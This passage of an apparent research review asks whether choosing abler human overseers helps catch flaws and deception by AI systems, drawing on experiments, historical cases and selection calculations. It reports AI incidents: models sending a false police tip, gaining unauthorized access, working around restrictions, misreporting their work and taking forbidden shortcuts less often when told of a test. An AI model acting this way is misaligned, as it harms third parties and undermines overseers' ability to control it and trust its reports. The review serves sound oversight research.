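If judgements follow normal curves with equal spread, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8 and an AUC of 0.76 to about 1.0. Participants with the accurate AI lost much of its advantage, and those with the poor AI did not significantly improve on its performance.

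People resisted accusations of deception most. On a 100-point scale, they moved the accurate AI's verdicts of deception an average of 17 points towards truthful, but its verdicts of truthfulness only about 3 points towards deceptive. They also moved further from its accusations when it was confident, perhaps partly because a person who prefers cautious scores will end up further from an extreme prediction than from a moderate one. That preference doesn't explain why people treated accusations so differently from verdicts of truthfulness. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people usually assume others are honest and are reluctant to call someone a liar.

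The study did not measure participants' intelligence. Participants did report how they thought they compared with the AI, and those who believed they were better departed further from its predictions (a correlation of 0.34). Most people are poor at detecting lies, so this confidence was probably misplaced. A clever overseer who overestimates their own skill could do more damage than a modest one who follows a system with a good record.

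The finding could matter for oversight because laboratories use AI monitors to flag suspicious behaviour by other AI systems. An overseer who finds it hard to believe that a familiar, helpful model has deceived anyone may dismiss even a monitor's highest-confidence warnings. However, people might be more willing to accuse a model than a person because doing so has fewer social consequences.

### When the overseer's answer is wrong

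Very able specialists can also reject correct work. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), leading physicists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations with their own solutions. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, got 49 of the 50 final answers right.

Astra's score looked lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong for differing from the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors in them. After they corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

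The experts had about as much domain expertise as anyone, and most were presumably very intelligent. Using their knowledge as an answer key still produced false alarms. This will happen more often as systems improve. Suppose a system gets 2% of problems wrong and an expert independently gets 6% wrong. In 1,000 problems, only the expert will be wrong on about 59, and only the system on about 19. So when the two disagree, the expert will be wrong about three times in four.

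An overseer who rejected every answer that conflicted with their own would then mostly be rejecting correct work. A good overseer would treat a disagreement as a reason to check both answers. Ability could help a great deal with this, since the physicists could find their own mistakes once they had a reason to look. However, comparing answers can't expose an error that the expert and the system share. Such errors may be common if the expert has used AI tools to work out the solution, as some of the physicists had.

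The systems' errors also suggest that overseers will need more skill as models improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, two of the weaker systems, took formulas from a paper about a five-dimensional problem and used them unchanged on a four-dimensional one, a mistake that an expert would see at once. Claude Opus 5.5, which got 46 answers right, made subtler mistakes. In one case, it used the starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data in the question. Those numbers might even have reassured an overseer who recognized the paper.

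Faulty answer keys are common in tests of AI. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit in which experts found flaws in all six sets of physics problems they checked. Of the supposed errors they examined, 63% were due to faults in the test materials, such as wrong reference solutions or ambiguous questions.

Experiments on human judges can also have wrong answer keys. Danry and colleagues give "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of their trivia items and list it as true. In the "honest" explanation the box is matte black, and in the "deceptive" one it is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the labels are swapped. One bad item among many would hardly change their results, but in general a wrong answer key hides the value of good judges, because the people most likely to know the truth lose marks and those who accept the false answer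 gain them.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combined a full test of people's general ability with a measure of how well they detect deliberate deception by an AI system. Two come close. Shaw and Nave measured fluid intelligence, but their assistant gave wrong answers to short puzzles that participants could solve themselves. Danry and colleagues used deliberately deceptive explanations, but measured how people think with only three puzzle questions.

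The AI had no hidden flaw to protect in either experiment. A more direct test would have overseers review a long series of work by an AI agent, such as code changes with logs. Some of the work would be sound, some would contain honest mistakes, and in the rest the agent would be told to hide a flaw and defend the work under questioning. Overseers could run the code, consult records and ask the agent questions, since intelligence seems most likely to help with these tasks. The researchers would count false alarms as well as hits, and check whether each overseer had found the real flaw. They would test domain expertise and general ability separately, to avoid mistaking one for the other.

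Such an experiment might need only about 150 overseers. Suppose general ability has a true correlation of 0.30 with d′, and the tests of both have a consistency of 0.75. The expected correlation between the two sets of scores is then 0.30 × 0.75, or about 0.23, and a sample of that size would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Most of the effort would go into reaching that consistency. Each person would need to review dozens of items, with enough honest faults and enough deceptive ones to score each kind separately, because an overseer who is good at finding mistakes may be no better than anyone else at finding lies.

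## Case reports of hidden flaws and deception

Unlike most of the experiments, real cases involve an author or a system with a flaw to defend or hide. They also show what happened after someone noticed the flaw. That person may have found it through exceptional ability, specialist knowledge, access to records, persistence or a mechanical check that almost anyone could have run.

### Gaps in two famous proofs

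In June 1993 the mathematician Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had been open for more than 350 years. A journal divided the manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz of Princeton, spent the summer checking a chapter line by line with a colleague, Luc Illusie, and emailed Wiles whenever a step was unclear. Wiles answered most of the questions quickly, but in late August Katz asked about a step that Wiles could not justify. The gap was serious, and Wiles needed another year and the help of Richard Taylor to repair the proof.

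Very few people could have found this gap. Wiles said later that even a mathematician would need two or three months of study to understand it. But Katz had missed it earlier that year, when Wiles presented this part of the argument to him in lectures and it seemed to work, according to Simon Singh's *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997). Katz was no more able by the summer, but he now had a written text, time to check every line and an author who had to answer questions.

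Referees don't usually work like this. According to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in the online mathematics magazine Plus, referees try to convince themselves that the methods are strong enough to prove the main result. A referee who did only that might have approved Wiles's manuscript.

Ability may have mattered more in the dispute over the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three numbers where a + b = c. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof of about 500 pages, which used so much new theory that few people could follow it. Peter Scholze got stuck at one result, Corollary 3.12, soon after the proof appeared, and so did other readers. That alone was weak evidence of an error, because a reader who can't follow a proof may be missing something.

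In March 2018 Scholze, who won the Fields Medal later that year, and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They then argued in *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018) that the proof of the corollary had a gap that small changes could not repair. They had simplified the argument until they could point to where it failed. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified away something essential. The journal of Mochizuki's institute published the papers in 2021.

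An overseer who objects to an AI system's argument could get the same reply. The system will sometimes be right, as GPT-6 Astra was when its answers differed from those of the physicists in *TheoPhysEval*. Even a very able overseer may then need another way to settle the disagreement.

### The Madoff fraud

Wiles and Mochizuki believed their own proofs, but the financier Bernard Madoff deceived his clients deliberately. For many years he sent them statements full of invented trades and used other clients' deposits to pay those who withdrew money. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, the statements showed balances totaling about $65 billion.

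Harry Markopolos, an options specialist at a Boston investment firm, had worked this out about nine years earlier, after the firm asked him for a product that could compete with Madoff's. He told Congress in 2009 that he suspected fraud within five minutes and proved it mathematically in about four hours. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and use options to limit losses. A fund like that should still lose money in many of the months when shares fall. The US stock market fell in roughly a third of months, but Madoff reported a loss in fewer than one in twenty. Markopolos also calculated that the whole market did not have enough of the relevant options to cover the holdings Madoff claimed.

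This reasoning was impressive, but it depended heavily on knowing how options work. Other specialists became suspicious too. In 2003, analysts at Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund known for hiring mathematicians and physicists, explained in internal emails why Madoff's reported trading made no sense. Renaissance reduced its exposure to Madoff but did not alert the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The SEC learned of the emails only when an examiner came across them by chance during a routine inspection in 2004.

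Markopolos repeatedly warned the SEC about Madoff between 2000 and 2008. The SEC Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) examined why the warnings didn't lead the SEC to uncover the fraud. The SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992, and had carried out three examinations and two investigations without uncovering it.

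Lack of expertise was part of the reason. Many of the staff were inexperienced, and one team consisted entirely of lawyers who knew little about trading in shares and options. They noticed contradictions in Madoff's answers but accepted implausible explanations. Some also distrusted Markopolos, seeing him as a competitor who might want a reward.

The most important failure was that nobody confirmed the trades with an independent source. The Depository Trust Company keeps central records of who holds US shares, and those records would have shown that Madoff didn't have the shares listed on the statements. In 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators his firm's account number there. He later told the Inspector General that he had expected this to end the scheme within days, but the investigators never followed it up. An earlier team had drafted a letter asking another body for trading data but never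 sent it. Examiners also didn't follow up when a financial institution told them that it had no record of activity in Madoff's account for the period they asked about.

A junior clerk could have made this check. More capable examiners might have been more likely to insist on it, but a rule requiring independent confirmation in every examination would have worked with the staff the SEC already had.

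No overseer stopped Madoff. He confessed to his sons during the 2008 financial crisis, after clients asked to withdraw more money than he had.

### Errors that computers find in proofs

Mathematics has a check that is even more mechanical than a call to a depository. Someone first translates the definitions, the theorem and the argument into a formal language such as Lean. A program then accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. To see how this exposes an error, take a well-known false proof that 2 = 1:

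1. Suppose a = b, and neither is zero.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorize: (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
5. Cancel a − b: a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

Step 5 is wrong because it divides by a − b, which is zero. A hurried reader may accept the step, but a proof checker will reject it without a proof that a − b is not zero, and no such proof exists.

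This kind of checking has exposed gaps that many able people had overlooked. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann, who later shared a Nobel prize, published a theorem about when people with the same starting beliefs can agree to disagree. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that a system built by Axiom Math flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated in his proof but never proved. When Scott Kominers, who has taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked colleagues about the assumption, they replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew it.

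A missing step doesn't make a theorem false, but the colleagues' reply suggests why nobody had complained. Experts can fill in a missing step from their own knowledge, perhaps without noticing, and they may be more generous when they trust the author. Expertise could therefore make some omissions harder to see.

Wheeler (2024) quotes a *New Scientist* article about a similar case, *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof*. Antoine Chambert-Loir of Université Paris Cité came across the error while translating the proof into a formal language, and mathematicians quickly fixed it.

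The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, has a much longer proof. The human version runs to about 15,000 pages, and specialists have been finding mistakes in it for decades. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues thank 18 readers by name for reporting errors in a series of books that presents the proof again. One is John Thompson, a Fields medallist whose work was central to the classification. Some of the mistakes were just wrong references.

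Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the proof on 26 October 2026, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The company says that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff produced it in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments. Thompson and the other readers were highly able experts, but few people have the time or patience to check 15,000 pages line by line.

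Proof checking still requires human judgement, because a computer can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement someone has written. The mathematical physicist John Baez mentions a case in which Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, found a trivial proof of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The proof was trivial because the formal version of the problem contained an error.

In an invented example, someone wants a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but types "less than 2" by mistake. If the numbers are positive, no even number is less than 2, so the statement is trivially true and the proof takes one line. The proof checker would accept it, so an overseer would have to read the statement and notice that it is the wrong one.

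This takes much less work than reading the proof, and is a good use of an able overseer's time. It could still be difficult if the statement depends on hundreds of definitions, and a deceptive system could hide a flaw in one of them.

Without a computer check, a tiny error can survive in a long argument. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One withdrawn manuscript has the date 18 September in its file name, so the error may have gone unnoticed inside the company for more than two weeks before publication.

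A sign error is easy to understand once pointed out, but finding it requires checking the right line in the right manuscript. Publication may have helped by letting many more people check. The two other papers depended on the same construction, so one discovery exposed the problem in all three.

### Incidents that came to light through records

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. They learned about it only when Anthropic told them 81 days after the model sent it, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website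 received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a report that the company discovered it more than two months after it happened. The spam label kept the tip away from detectives, but it didn't alert anyone that an AI system was submitting false information. A brilliant detective reading the tip might have guessed that it was false, but would have had little chance of tracing it to a test at Anthropic. The company had records that could show the connection, but nobody there found the incident in them during that time.

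The case belongs to a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published two days after notifying the police. The review sorts the behaviour into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had minimal impact, and it notified each government agency involved. Fortune reports that the company describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. These failures to follow limits are serious, but they are not necessarily attempts to mislead an overseer.

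Anthropic's earlier *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows in more detail how such incidents come to light. It covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

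Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. It had used AI agents to identify which transcripts to scan, and they missed some. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They contained the fourth case, from January. The first search missed it because it didn't cover the right transcripts, so a smarter reader of the 141,000 would have missed it too.

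Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript and 1,800 working hours a year, human review would have taken about 85 person-years. Human overseers can therefore contribute mainly by deciding what to search for and by judging the few cases that remain.

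The wider search found all four known cases again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that catches only 47% of such cases would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find.

A person with the right records can also misread them at first. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents cheat on their tasks. An automatic grader marked some runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. Peralice skimmed them and thought the grader was making mistakes, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the numbers the model gave when describing its solutions differed slightly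 from those in its code, and that the difference materially changed what the solutions did.

Peralice calls this lying, though the mismatch alone doesn't prove that the model intended to mislead. Peralice's first reaction resembles that of the participants in Loconte and colleagues' experiment, who resisted an AI's accusations more than its reassurances. Comparing the model's words with its code took care and some programming knowledge, but probably not exceptional intelligence.

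### What made the difference

| What exposed the flaw | Case | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Experts questioning the author | Wiles's proof | About two months from the announcement |
| Experts questioning the author | Mochizuki's proof | More than five years |
| A specialist's calculation | Madoff's fraud | A few hours, but the fraud continued for about nine years |
| A mechanical check | Aumann's proof | 50 years |
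| A mechanical check | The proof that Chambert-Loir translated | About 60 years |
| A search of the company's records | The false tip in Philadelphia | More than two months |
| A search of the company's records | The fourth case of unauthorized access | About seven months |
| Comparing a model's claims with its code | Fable 5.2's misreported numbers | A second look |

The two disputed proofs are the best evidence that exceptional ability helps people find flaws, since hardly anyone else could have found those gaps, but even in these cases ability can't be separated from expertise. Katz, Scholze and Stix had spent their careers in number theory and related fields, and an equally intelligent biologist would have made no progress on either proof. Each proof's author also cooperated with them, whereas Madoff gave the SEC false answers.

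Ability seems to have mattered most in thinking of a good check. Markopolos compared Madoff's claims with the size of the options market, which Madoff couldn't fake. People of ordinary ability can often repeat such a check once someone has thought of it. Having a few exceptional people design the checks may therefore matter more to a laboratory than having exceptional people carry them all out.

Persistence mattered too, but it was not always enough. Katz kept asking questions until Wiles could no longer answer them. Markopolos wrote to the SEC for eight years, but the people who could have acted on his warnings didn't. In the AI incident that AISI reported in July 2026, by contrast, someone challenged the agent's code in public, and the project's maintainer had the authority to refuse it.

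### The cases nobody hears about

Case reports can show that something is possible, such as a specialist detecting a fraud in an afternoon. They can't show how often it happens, because undetected flaws go unreported. For example, three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts count only the errors that someone had found after one day, so they don't establish an error rate of 0.4%.

A discovery also gets more attention when the person who made it is memorable. Suppose that 200 exceptionally able people and 800 others each review one flawed item, and 10% of each group find the flaw. The exceptional group makes 20 discoveries and the others make 80. If journalists cover half of the exceptional group's discoveries but only 5% of the others', they will write ten stories about exceptional people and four about everyone else. Exceptional people would then account for 71% of the reported discoveries,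 even though they were no more likely to find a flaw.

The stories rarely include false alarms either. In 2019 Markopolos accused General Electric of a $38 billion accounting fraud. The company denied it and stayed solvent, although in 2020 it paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about parts of its business. One correct accusation doesn't show how well someone can tell fraud from honest business. The SEC's failure may also seem more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time, when its staff had to pick out the good warnings from many others.

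The comparison of discovery times is also biased. The AI incidents seem to have come to light much faster than the gaps in old proofs, but any 2026 incident known by December 2026 must have been found within a year. Any that will take five years to find are missing from the comparison.

A test that finds nothing is also becoming weaker evidence that a model is safe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one advanced AI system to monitor another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) tested new models before release and found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

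One reason for caution is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model closely related to Fable 5.2. A judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice by Mythos in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

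Peralice measured the effect directly in one setting. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a test of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice chose the setting because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other settings. The added sentence may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well.

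If the effect is real, an overseer who saw only the second set of runs would underestimate the problem by a factor of about five. A smarter overseer reading the same runs would not do much better, because most of the misconduct would not appear in them. An able overseer could do more good earlier, by designing tests that the model can't tell apart from ordinary work.

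## Calculations of what selecting overseers would gain

A laboratory that chooses overseers with a test can estimate the benefit from three numbers: how well the test predicts detection skill, how selective the laboratory can be, and how much candidates differ in skill. Nobody has measured all three for overseers of AI, so the calculations below use values from other tasks or assumed values.

### Choosing the top tenth

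If skill rises in a straight line with test scores, the expected gain is

gain in d′ = r × i × s

Here r is the correlation between test score and d′ among candidates, i is how many standard deviations above average the chosen people score on the test, and s is the standard deviation of d′ among candidates.

When test scores follow a normal curve, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If scores correlate with detection skill at 0.1, overseers chosen from that top 10% would average 0.18 standard deviations above the mean in detection skill. Correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 would raise that to 0.53 and 0.88. Choosing by true skill would give the full 1.75, so the correlation equals the fraction of the possible gain that the test achieves.

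Suppose candidates average 40% hits at 10% false alarms, which is a d′ of 1.03, and the standard deviation of d′ among them, s, is 0.4. Results from the BMJ's peer reviewers give some support for that spread. After allowing for luck, a reviewer one standard deviation above average found almost four of the nine planted errors, while the average reviewer found 2.6. That is a difference of about 0.4 in d′ if both flagged sound work equally often. However, some of the spread probably came from differences in effort.

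The table assumes that the chosen overseers keep their false alarms at 10% and review 50 flawed items.

| Correlation of test with d′ | Gain in d′ | Hit rate | Flawed items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (choosing at random) | 0 | 40% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 43% | 21 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 48% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 54% | 27 |
| 1 (perfect selection) | 0.70 | 67% | 34 |

A correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable guess for general ability, but not a safe one. Numeracy correlated at 0.25 with accuracy in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, while general ability correlated at only 0.08 with recognizing AI-generated faces. The estimate must also hold among applicants. A correlation of 0.40 in the general population shrinks to 0.18 among people already in the top tenth for ability. Choosing the best tenth of that group would raise the hit rate to only about 45%, even if its members still differed as much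 in d′ as the general population.

Selection improves accuracy much less where people barely differ in ability. In the standard lie-detection experiment, judges average 54% accuracy, and Bond and DePaulo's corrected estimate of the spread in ability is a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The top 1% of judges would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting them perfectly would add only about two points. Selecting the top 1% by an IQ test that correlates 0.3 with lie-detection ability would add 0.6 points. If the true standard deviation is 4 points, which is plausible given the statistical objections to that estimate, perfect selection would add almost 11 points and the IQ test about 3.

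### Adding a second overseer

The laboratory could instead keep its ordinary overseers and have two of them review each item. If they work independently and the laboratory flags an item whenever either objects, the hit rate rises to 64% (1 − 0.6²). False alarms also rise, to 19% (1 − 0.9²), so much of the apparent gain comes from a lower threshold for flagging. If both overseers were strict enough to bring the pair's false alarms back to 10%, the pair's hit rate would be about 47%.

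Averaging does better. Each overseer rates how suspicious an item is, and the laboratory flags items whose average rating is high enough. With two equally good and independent overseers, chance errors partly cancel, and d′ grows by a factor of √2, from 1.03 to 1.45. At a 10% false alarm rate, the hit rate is then 57%. To match this by selection, a laboratory choosing the top tenth would need a test with a correlation of about 0.6.

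The catch is independence. Two overseers who trained in the same place may find the same flawed argument convincing. If ρ is the correlation between their ratings among items that are equally sound or flawed, the pair's d′ is

d′ of one overseer × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

| Correlation between the two overseers (ρ) | Hit rate of the pair at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 0.4 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 45% |
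| 1 | 40% |

At a correlation of 0.4 between overseers, adding a second one helps about as much as choosing the top tenth with a test that correlates at 0.3. With the same correlation between every pair, even an unlimited number of overseers would catch only 63%.

A group can be less accurate than its individual members when they share a blind spot. In Law and colleagues' second study, judges were right about one speaker only 18% of the time. A majority of three such judges would be right about that speaker roughly 9% of the time.

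The medical evidence mostly favours using more people over selecting better ones. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, pooled the diagnoses that physicians and medical students had given for online cases. Groups as small as two beat individuals, accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine, and groups of non-specialists beat single specialists on cases matched to the specialist's field. But *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spinal images, found that groups beat their best member only when the members were similarly skilled. The formula for averaging gives the same result. If two independent overseers get equal weight, their average is worse than the first overseer alone whenever the second's d′ is less than about 41% of the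 first's.

*Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* describes an experiment in which groups of five or seven people decided whether a noisy display contained a signal. They did best with a simple majority and worse when the rule required more agreement. A laboratory worried about missed faults would therefore do better to ask each overseer to be more suspicious than to adopt an extreme voting rule.

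Selection can also be combined with a second overseer. Two independent overseers from the top tenth, chosen with a test that correlates at 0.3, would catch about 68%. Testing candidates is mostly a one-time expense, apart from any higher salaries, while a second overseer doubles the hours spent on every item.

### What to test candidates on

A laboratory could also test for things other than general ability. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared many ways of choosing staff. The last column below shows the result of using each one in the worked case, if it predicted d′ as well as it predicts job performance. That is a large assumption, since supervisors' ratings of job performance measure much besides finding faults.

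| Method | Average correlation with job performance | Correlation exceeded in about 90% of settings | Hit rate after choosing the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 52% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 51% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 49% |
| General ability test | 0.31 | 0.13 | 49% |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.05 | 49% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 42% |

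In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same planned questions, and in a work sample they do part of the job. The size of the correlation for general ability is in dispute, and Sackett and colleagues also list a newer estimate of 0.23, which would give 46%. They point out that the best methods tend to be specific to the job. Those methods don't suit every vacancy. A job-knowledge test, for example, doesn't help choose among people the employer will train from scratch, and for them general ability may be one of the better predictors available.

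Airport security has tested this kind of selection on a real detection job. In *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening* (2006), Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger studied a test in which candidates see 256 X-ray images of bags for four seconds each and say whether each contains a gun or knife. Half the bags are harmless, so false alarms lower a candidate's score. The researchers could compare scores with performance at work because airports insert images of fictional threats into the X-rays of passengers' bags and tell the screener afterwards. Over 17 months, the scores of 86 screeners correlated at 0.41 with how well they detected these threats. For a second test, which covers knowledge of all kinds of prohibited items, the correlation was 0.54.

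Screeners hired with the first test also scored higher on the second test, about a year later, than colleagues hired without it, who had almost ten years of experience on average. The airport did not assign people to the groups at random, and the newer group was 14 years younger on average. The difference in scores remained after adjustment for age and experience, but other changes in hiring could explain part of it. General reasoning may contribute to the skill, since CASRA (2020), which helped develop the test, reports that logical thinking and spatial ability correlate with detecting threats in X-ray images.

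The equivalent for AI oversight would be a trial on planted errors. In the worked case, a trial with 20 flawed and 20 sound items would measure each candidate's d′ with a standard error of about 0.48, larger than the true spread of 0.4 among candidates. Scores would still correlate at about 0.64 with true skill at that kind of item, and choosing the top tenth would give a hit rate of 58%. Real flaws differ from planted ones, however. If skill at catching planted flaws correlated at only 0.6 with skill at catching real ones, the correlation between trial scores and skill at catching real flaws would be 0.39. The hit rate would then fall to 51%, still slightly better than the 48% from a general ability test with a correlation of 0.3.

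A trial has to include the faults that matter most. If it contains only honest mistakes, it might select people who are no better than average at catching a system that hides a flaw and defends it. A trial also goes out of date as models change, whereas general ability may help people find faults that nobody has thought of planting. That is a reason to use both kinds of test, perhaps with a test of general ability as a cheap first screen.

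### Adding an AI judge

A second reviewer could be an AI system, which costs little per item and may make different mistakes from a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to oversight, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. The errors of human groups correlated at 0.41 with those of an AI model, while the errors of the two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, correlated at 0.60 with each other. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) also found, using fake photographs of evidence such as damaged goods, that the errors of four AI models were strongly correlated with one another but largely uncorrelated with people's errors.

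Asking the same model again adds almost nothing. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated answers from one model typically had a correlation of essentially 1 in their underlying errors, and that a majority vote of three barely beat a single answer. Combining judges whose errors are independent also helps little if each judge is inaccurate. On the most convincing fakes in Tan and colleagues' study, people did no better than chance and the models caught about 6%.

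A simple way to combine the two is to have a person and an AI system judge each item separately, accept their answer if they agree, and ask a second person if they don't. If a person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, the scheme is right with probability

pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the scheme is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority of three people. The second person is needed for only 38% of items. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the scheme on six sets of real judgements, including skin cancer diagnoses and forecasts of world events. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. The advantage shrinks as human and AI errors become more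 alike.

This arrangement also makes better use of a few exceptional overseers. If one of the two people is right 85% of the time instead of 70%, accuracy rises to 88.3%, whichever of them goes first. But as the tie-breaker, the exceptional one sees 38% of the items instead of all of them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, recommend using scarce top performers as tie-breakers. They compared the scheme with the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice, using more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets. The scheme was more accurate in all ten, by 4.5 points overall. With a top performer as tie-breaker, its advantage was 17 points for weak first reviewers and 5.6 points for strong ones.

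However, overall accuracy can be the wrong goal for oversight. The scheme did better because the AI was right 77% of the time and tie-breakers usually sided with it when it was right. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time. People who received the AI's advice after forming their own opinion kept their correct answer in 80% of such cases. If the AI is a monitor that has missed a deception, tie-breakers could therefore overrule a reviewer who caught it. This may happen less often in practice, because a reviewer who has found a real fault can usually show it to the tie-breaker, whereas tie-breakers in these datasets saw only the original item.

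Another approach is to use the human answer only when the AI seems unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI model was right 87.7% of the time and human majorities 80.6%, but on items where the AI had low confidence, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Combining the two by confidence beat the AI alone. Later attempts on other tasks were disappointing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gained 0.4 points over the AI alone, too little to distinguish from luck. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets and methods, which on average did 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two sources.

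In Shi and colleagues' data, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%, compared with Sonnet's 65%. Both studies recruited people online rather than specialists, and abler or more expert overseers might correct more of the AI's errors. But seeing the AI's answers first could cancel that advantage. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people who first saw its three likeliest answers were 20.6% accurate, compared with 36.7% for people without help. The researchers did not assign people to these conditions at random, but the gap is large, and it fits the evidence that an AI's answer can hide differences between good and bad judges. Having overseers commit to a verdict before they see the AI's answer would not require higher salaries.

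### What selection costs

The top-tenth calculation requires ten qualified candidates for every post. A laboratory that needs 20 overseers who understand its training code may find only 40. It would then choose the top half, who average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. A test with a correlation of 0.3 would raise hits from 40% to about 44%. Widening the search to clever people who don't know the code could lose more in expertise than it gained in ability.

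Strict selection can also produce overseers who think alike. Suppose the ratings of two ordinary overseers have a correlation of 0.2, and averaging them gives a hit rate of 52%. Choosing both overseers from the top tenth on the same test would raise the hit rate to 62% if the correlation stayed at 0.2. If the chosen pair came from the same few universities and the correlation rose to 0.5, the hit rate would be 56%, and more than half of the gain would be lost. A high cut-off on a general ability test would also narrow the range of backgrounds much more than a high cut-off on a structured interview. In the American data that Sackett and colleagues report, the average gap between Black and White people is 0.79 standard deviations on general ability tests and 0.23 in structured interviews.

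Able people might also trust their own judgement too much, as some participants in Loconte and colleagues' experiment probably did. There is no direct evidence that selecting for ability would make this worse, and little sign that it would help. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how they used AI advice, even though high performers were better at the task itself.

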